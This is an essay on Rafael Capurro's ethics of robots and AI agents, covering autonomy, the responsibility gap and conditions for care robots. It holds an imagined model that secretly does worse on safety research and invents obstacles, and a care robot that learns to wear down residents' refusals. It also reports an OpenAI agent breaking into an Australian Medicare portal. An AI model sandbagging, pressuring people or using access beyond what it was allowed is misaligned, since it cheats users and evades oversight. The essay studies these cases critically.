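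A chatbot has never been hungry or had to cross a room, so its lack of a body is a good argument against treating it as one of us. The argument from the body is weaker against a robot that learns with one. A walking robot might damage a knee joint, fall, work out a new gait and afterwards avoid gravel. Its past would then affect how it moves, and a failing battery would give it something like a need. Capurro himself writes that what an agent is made of conditions the beliefs, needs and desires it can have, and he expects some useful results from building robots on that principle.

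Capurro could say that the robot has a body as a physical object (*Körper*) but no lived body (*Leib*), because nobody lives in it. This may well be true, but if no behaviour could ever count against it, the distinction between *Leib* and *Körper* serves the same purpose as Kant's distinction between the free and the natural, and is just as hard to check. If a lived body instead consists of needs, a history and a place among others, engineers might supply it by degrees, and the exclusion of machines would then depend on how far engineering has progressed.

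Interplay alone cannot determine who counts as a who either. If acknowledgement by others were what made someone a who, slave owners would have turned people into whats by refusing it, which Capurro plainly doesn't believe. Something about the enslaved person made the refusal wrong, and a theory of who counts as a who needs an account of what that was. The ability to suffer and to care how one's life goes is an obvious candidate, though it would give a sheepdog a much stronger claim than a robot.

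### A programmer who cannot explain the program

Capurro had published all his own arguments by 30 July 2020, when he last updated his survey of roboethics, more than two years before ChatGPT was released. He had remarked even earlier that nothing in robotics compares with human capabilities. That remark is still fair for housework, because the robotics site that published Weng's interview reported in October 2026 that no robot can reliably do all of the laundry, and that even folding is a challenge.

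The remark's claim about intelligence is out of date. Descartes thought no machine could ever arrange words to answer whatever people said to it, but language models now do this routinely. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school pupils, which was enough for a gold medal. On Capurro's Kantian premises, this does not make the models morally autonomous, because theoretical intelligence is not moral freedom.

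Capurro claims that a program's evaluations and decisions depend in the end on its programmers. The claim fits PERI, a robot that the American researcher Selmer Bringsjord used to argue that robots have no will of their own. PERI either holds a globe, which stands for doing good, or drops it, which stands for doing wrong, and a program that people wrote determines which it does. Bringsjord says that adding a random factor would make PERI surprising but not free.

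AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go by playing against itself, fits the claim less well. Chai and Railton report that its developers argued it played better as they removed human input. The developers chose the games and wrote the learning procedure, but the moves were new to everyone. Chai and Railton add that, for now, people set most of the goals of AI systems and leave the plans and sub-goals to the machine.

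An imagined case makes even that harder to maintain. Suppose a company finds that its language model, without disclosing it, does worse work on some safety research than on equally hard tasks of other kinds. The model abandons working solutions and invents obstacles. The drop correlates with ethical doubts that the model expresses about the work, and it grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which developers reward some outputs over others. The company's engineers look for the exact cause but do not find it.

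Such a model would not fit Capurro's definition of robot autonomy, because it would have learned to do something its makers neither wanted nor intended. If "dependent on the programmers" means that programmers control the outcome, the claim would be false here, though the behaviour would still have come from training that the company designed and ran. But Sullins compares programmers to parents, who influence their children's moral decisions without being the only cause, and we don't conclude from this that children never come to decide for themselves.

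In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä give a better version of the claim, which Capurro could use. They start from the philosopher Alfred Mele's view that autonomy depends partly on an agent's history, and argue from it that even a robot with every capacity that moral agency usually requires would lack autonomy, because it is a product of engineering. This is persuasive for a robot whose maker installs its values on purpose, but harder to apply to the imagined model, whose makers cannot say how its behaviour arose. A defender of the argument would also have to explain why engineering undermines autonomy more than a strict upbringing does.

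The model's conduct would be weaker evidence of moral reflection than it first appears. Its doubts and poor work occur together, but training could have produced both, so the doubts may not have caused the poor work. The secrecy also fits badly with Capurro's idea of ethics, in which people question customs in front of others who can answer back. The model could have refused openly and given a reason, as a conscientious objector does.

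Still, secrecy doesn't prove that reflection was absent. A clerk who secretly loses deportation files may have thought harder about right and wrong than a colleague who processes them on time. To tell reflection from habit, researchers would need to know whether the gap closes when someone gives the model a good reason to think a task is harmless, and whether the doubts persist when the wording changes. Even a clear result would not satisfy Capurro on Kantian grounds, because no observation can reveal freedom in Kant's sense, but it would bear directly on his other test, whether an agent can criticise its own rules.

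Capurro thinks such inquiries are a poor use of time. He calls it "cynical" to speculate and spend public money on artificial agents with whom people would share moral responsibilities, when people do not meet their existing responsibilities towards some six billion human beings. In 2008 he asked why anyone should create millions of artificial moral agents when the earth already has so many moral agents. This is an argument about priorities and has no bearing on whether a machine could be a moral agent. It is a good argument against anyone who sets out to manufacture artificial persons while real people go hungry. It does not apply to a company that finds that its product fails without reporting the failure, because the people who rely on the product have an interest in knowing why.

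## Who is responsible for what autonomous systems do

Before he wrote his paper on agents, Capurro was already asking who is responsible when robots cause harm. At a workshop in Pisa in 2007, he argued that there was no need yet to discuss whether robots are persons. In the published version, *Ethics and Robotics* (Capurro, 2009), he wanted ethicists to learn from bioethics and avoid abstract debates about whether robots have agency or intentions. He asked instead who is responsible when a team of humans and robots produces a result that nobody wanted.

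People traditionally hold a single actor responsible, which is difficult when a surgeon, a technician and a robot operate together. Capurro points out that even one person can be responsible at several levels: for her own well-being, to her family and friends, in a professional role, as a citizen, and as a human being. A technician who notices that a surgical robot drifts to the left has a professional duty to tell the hospital. If the hospital ignores her, she may have a duty as a citizen to tell the regulator. Capurro also asks whether people can delegate responsibility and whether institutions can be morally responsible for robots, but leaves both questions open. In his 2020 memoir, he repeats several of the questions from Pisa without answering them.

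In his interview with Weng, Capurro says that machines are amoral but not neutral, because anything people invent changes how they live. For example, a nursing home that owns a lifting robot can employ fewer nurses. He adds that whoever sets a machine's rules also chooses the situations they cover. For that reason, he says that any dilemma the rules don't cover is ours. He does not claim that a human decision would end less tragically.

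"Ours" could mean the programmer, the buyer or the whole public. Capurro is more specific in the 2019 chapter, where he writes that a person's dependence on a humanoid robot is acceptable only if there is "a who behind the what", meaning someone who takes responsibility for how the robot's actions affect that person.

### A care robot and a refused lift

The chapter also sets practical conditions for using such robots:

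- **Context:** people decide in advance what the robot is for and where it may act.
- **Standard situations:** the robot acts by itself only in situations that people can foresee and in which they can keep the risks low.
- **Consent:** the person it deals with has given informed consent beforehand to the rules it follows.
- **Monitoring:** if the robot adapts its behaviour, the people responsible for it check regularly what it now does and limit its autonomy.
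- **Freedom:** the person can always choose something the algorithm does not offer, whether because something unforeseen has happened or because her customs differ from those in the program.

In a hypothetical nursing home, a robot lifts residents out of bed at seven each morning because lying still for too long causes pressure sores. Edith agreed to this in the spring. One night in November, her roommate of nine years dies in the next bed. In the morning, Edith refuses the lift because she wants to stay beside her friend until the family comes. The designers planned for residents who are asleep, in pain or too heavy, but they did not foresee a refusal like hers.

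Under Capurro's conditions, the robot should stop and call a nurse. Its job is to move Edith from the bed to a chair, not to decide how long she may mourn. But the robot may be unable to detect that the situation is unusual. If it registers only the word "no", it cannot distinguish Edith from a man who wants another ten minutes' sleep. The safest rule is therefore to stop the lift at any refusal. This rule is crude and will irritate the staff, but it does not require the robot to understand grief.

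The manager can produce the consent form that Edith signed, but it is less help than it seems because she signed it with ordinary mornings in mind. Her consent, like the designers' rules, is limited by what somebody could imagine in advance, so her freedom to refuse has to override it. Capurro does not rank the two, but his statement that people should "always" have this freedom suggests that he would agree.

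Monitoring matters most if the robot learns. Suppose it has learned that residents who refuse a lift usually give in when it asks a third time in a cheerful voice. It asks more and more often, and refusals fall. This would look like progress on a chart of completed lifts, so somebody must also read the record of refusals and ask why they fell. Capurro wants regular monitoring especially where people are physically or mentally weak, and suggests that the law could require it in health care.

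Capurro also distinguishes between care that takes over for a person and care that helps her look after herself. A robot that lifts Edith anyway takes over. A nurse might ask how long she needs, and turn her slightly to take the weight off her hip. But if the home has cut the night shift to one nurse for sixty residents because robots do the lifting, the nurse may arrive an hour late. The manager who drew up the rota should then answer for Edith's morning. The "who behind the what" has to be someone with enough knowledge and authority to change what happens. Otherwise the home can name the nurse as the responsible person, which makes her easy to blame but gives her no control.

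### The responsibility gap

The main objection to Capurro's position is that sometimes no person is responsible for what a machine does. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued this in "The Responsibility Gap" (2004). We can fairly hold people responsible for a machine's actions only if they know enough about how it will behave and can control it. But a machine that keeps learning in use can change its behaviour in ways that neither its maker nor its operator can predict. In Edith's nursing home, for instance, nobody wrote a rule telling the robot to wear people down. Matthias concludes that in such cases it would be unjust to blame either the maker or the operator.

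Dante Marino and Guglielmo Tamburrini discuss the same problem in "Learning Robots and Human Responsibility" (2006), whose abstract Capurro reproduces in his survey of roboethics. They examine the limits on predicting and explaining the behaviour of robots that learn from experience, and argue that any policy for assigning responsibility and liability has to take these limits into account. Capurro knew the problem from the ETHICBOTS project, which Tamburrini led.

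In "Mind the Gap" (2017), the philosopher David Gunkel widens the objection. People usually treat a technology as a tool and hold whoever makes or uses it responsible. Gunkel argues that autonomous machines, learning machines and social robots challenge this view. One of his examples is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release in 2016. Microsoft apologised for failing to anticipate this, but Gunkel notes that the apology fell short of taking responsibility for the messages.

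Capurro does not set out a reply to Matthias in the interview or the 2019 chapter, but his conditions allow one. The following is a reconstruction:

1. People who put a learning machine to use among others can know that they cannot fully predict it.
2. Using it anyway is a choice, and they control that choice.
3. They are therefore responsible for the choice and for the harm that results, including harm they could not foresee in detail.
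4. If nobody is able and willing to take this responsibility, there is no "who" behind the machine, and people should not use it in that setting.

According to this reply, a responsibility gap is a reason to restrict the use of a machine, and blaming the machine would not close the gap. Capurro comes closest to saying this in his advice to Weng that we should let robots act where we can exclude the unforeseeable "as far as possible".

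Matthias considered giving up such machines but dismissed the idea as unrealistic. He may well be right that people won't give them up, but if they insist on using a machine that nobody can answer for, that hardly excuses them.

The third step of the reply is weaker. Suppose the makers test the robot thoroughly, the home monitors it properly, and it still injures someone in a way that nobody could have expected. It seems unfair to blame them for the bad result of a reasonable decision. The law can still make the firm pay without finding anyone at fault, as it already does for some defective products. Peter Asaro, another contributor to the journal issue in which Marino and Tamburrini published, recommends looking to legal theory partly because the practical aim is to prevent robots from doing harm and people from unjustly avoiding responsibility. The law can settle who pays, but there may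 still be some harm for which nobody deserves blame. That was true of accidents long before there were robots, so it gives us no special reason to blame the machine.

### The Medicare breach

Capurro's conditions are fairly easy to apply to a lifting robot because it has one job. They are much harder to apply to general-purpose AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observes that the most advanced AI differs from conventional tools because it can serve many purposes. Customers buy such agents partly because they cannot list in advance everything they will want done. Read strictly, Capurro's conditions would rule these products out, since nobody can list the standard situations for a tool meant to handle tasks nobody foresaw.

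In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. The agent was an internal model, not a product on sale, so the case tests Capurro's conditions for commercial agents only indirectly. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages that the government released. The agent's task was to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the server without a password, read parts of internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

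OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff noticed the email about a day and a half later.

Several of Capurro's conditions failed here. Nothing effectively confined the agent to published data, and it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Monitoring caught the breach only weeks later. The case also exposes a weakness in the conditions. Capurro asks for the consent of the person who deals with the robot, but an agent on the internet can affect those who have not consented, such as Services Australia, and even people who have never heard of it.

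OpenAI accepted responsibility as a company in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It acknowledged that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation, apologised, and admitted that it should have handled its response better. It said one way it intends to "take accountability for the situation" is to work with Australia on how developers and governments identify, disclose and respond to such behaviour by AI systems.

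Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised again at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October, after chief executive Sam Altman declined to appear. According to Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, Kwon called the breaches accidental and "not super sophisticated". He promised immediate notification in future and a review of agent tests back to November 2025, and he supported mandatory reporting. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that new monitoring lets staff stop training if a model uses the internet in a way it should not.

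Capurro could approve of much of this, since the company apologised for what its models did and did not blame them. But beyond the apology, it offered only cooperation and better procedures. Pearlman's account of the hearing does not identify anyone who decided to run the model without the usual safeguards, so although there was a company behind the "what", it is less clear that there was a "who".

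On 10 November the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that a government review also suggested a new "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit it if a model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, did not directly answer when reporters asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law.

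The proposed offence is close to the reconstructed reply because it would hold the company responsible for its precautions, whether or not anyone had predicted what the model would do. But it is milder than the reply's third step, because a company that had taken reasonable precautions would have a defence.

The breach is therefore a poor example of a responsibility gap. Perhaps nobody at OpenAI expected the agent to break into a Medicare portal, but the company chose to run a model with internet access and without the usual safeguards.

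The number of runs is a bigger problem for Capurro. He wants the people responsible for a machine to monitor how its behaviour changes, but no staff could read billions of runs. They would need other programs to choose which runs to show them, and those programs can miss things too. It might be more practical to limit what an agent can reach, such as which websites, accounts and sums of money, than to list the situations it may face. This would keep Capurro's aim of minimising risk but give up his demand for standard situations. The limits would have to be outside the agent's control. They would also make the agent less useful, so companies have a commercial reason to keep them loose.

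### Responsibility as a role

Kwon apologised on behalf of a company, and nothing suggests that he had run the model himself. His apology makes more sense in the Japanese tradition described by Naho Kitano, a researcher whom Capurro quotes in the 2019 chapter, though it may look like public relations to anyone who thinks of responsibility as strictly personal. *Rinri*, the Japanese word for ethics, means the study of the community and of how to achieve harmony in human relationships. Kitano writes that in classical Japan the individual was inseparable from a status or social role, and that virtue lay in carrying out the role's responsibility towards the community.

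Kitano contrasts this with a more individualistic West, but the contrast is easy to exaggerate. European ministers sometimes resign over their officials' mistakes, and the levels of responsibility that Capurro distinguished in 2007 include professional roles.

Capurro also published a dialogue on robots with Makoto Nakada of the University of Tsukuba in 2013. In a passage that Capurro quotes in the memoir, Nakada says the real challenge in Japan is to consider how robots become part of the interplay between Japanese minds. He explains that this interplay draws on the Buddhist tradition of selflessness (*mu*) and on sharing a common place (*ba*). Capurro told Weng that Western views of robots differ because they go back to Descartes, who separated the mind from the outside world.

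Nakada's view challenges Capurro's justification for his conclusion. Capurro's "who" is a self that answers for itself, and a tradition that denies the self cannot easily rely on such an idea. But it can still require someone to fill the role of answering for Edith's robot. Roles also help answer the question about institutions that Capurro left open in 2007. For example, a new manager who inherits a bad rota is responsible for it because she now holds the post, even though she did not write it.

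The conclusion would change only if a robot could hold such a role. Kitano's account does not support the claim that a robot that takes over a nurse's lifting also takes on part of her responsibility, because carrying out a responsibility involves more than completing the task. A nurse who has wronged Edith can apologise, make amends and lose her colleagues' respect, but the manager can only repair the robot or send it back. Nakada gives robots a place in the interplay between minds, but he does not say that they have minds or can answer for anything. Capurro is slightly more cautious about the future than about cultural differences, and writes in the memoir that artificial intelligences are "(so far)" a what and not a who.
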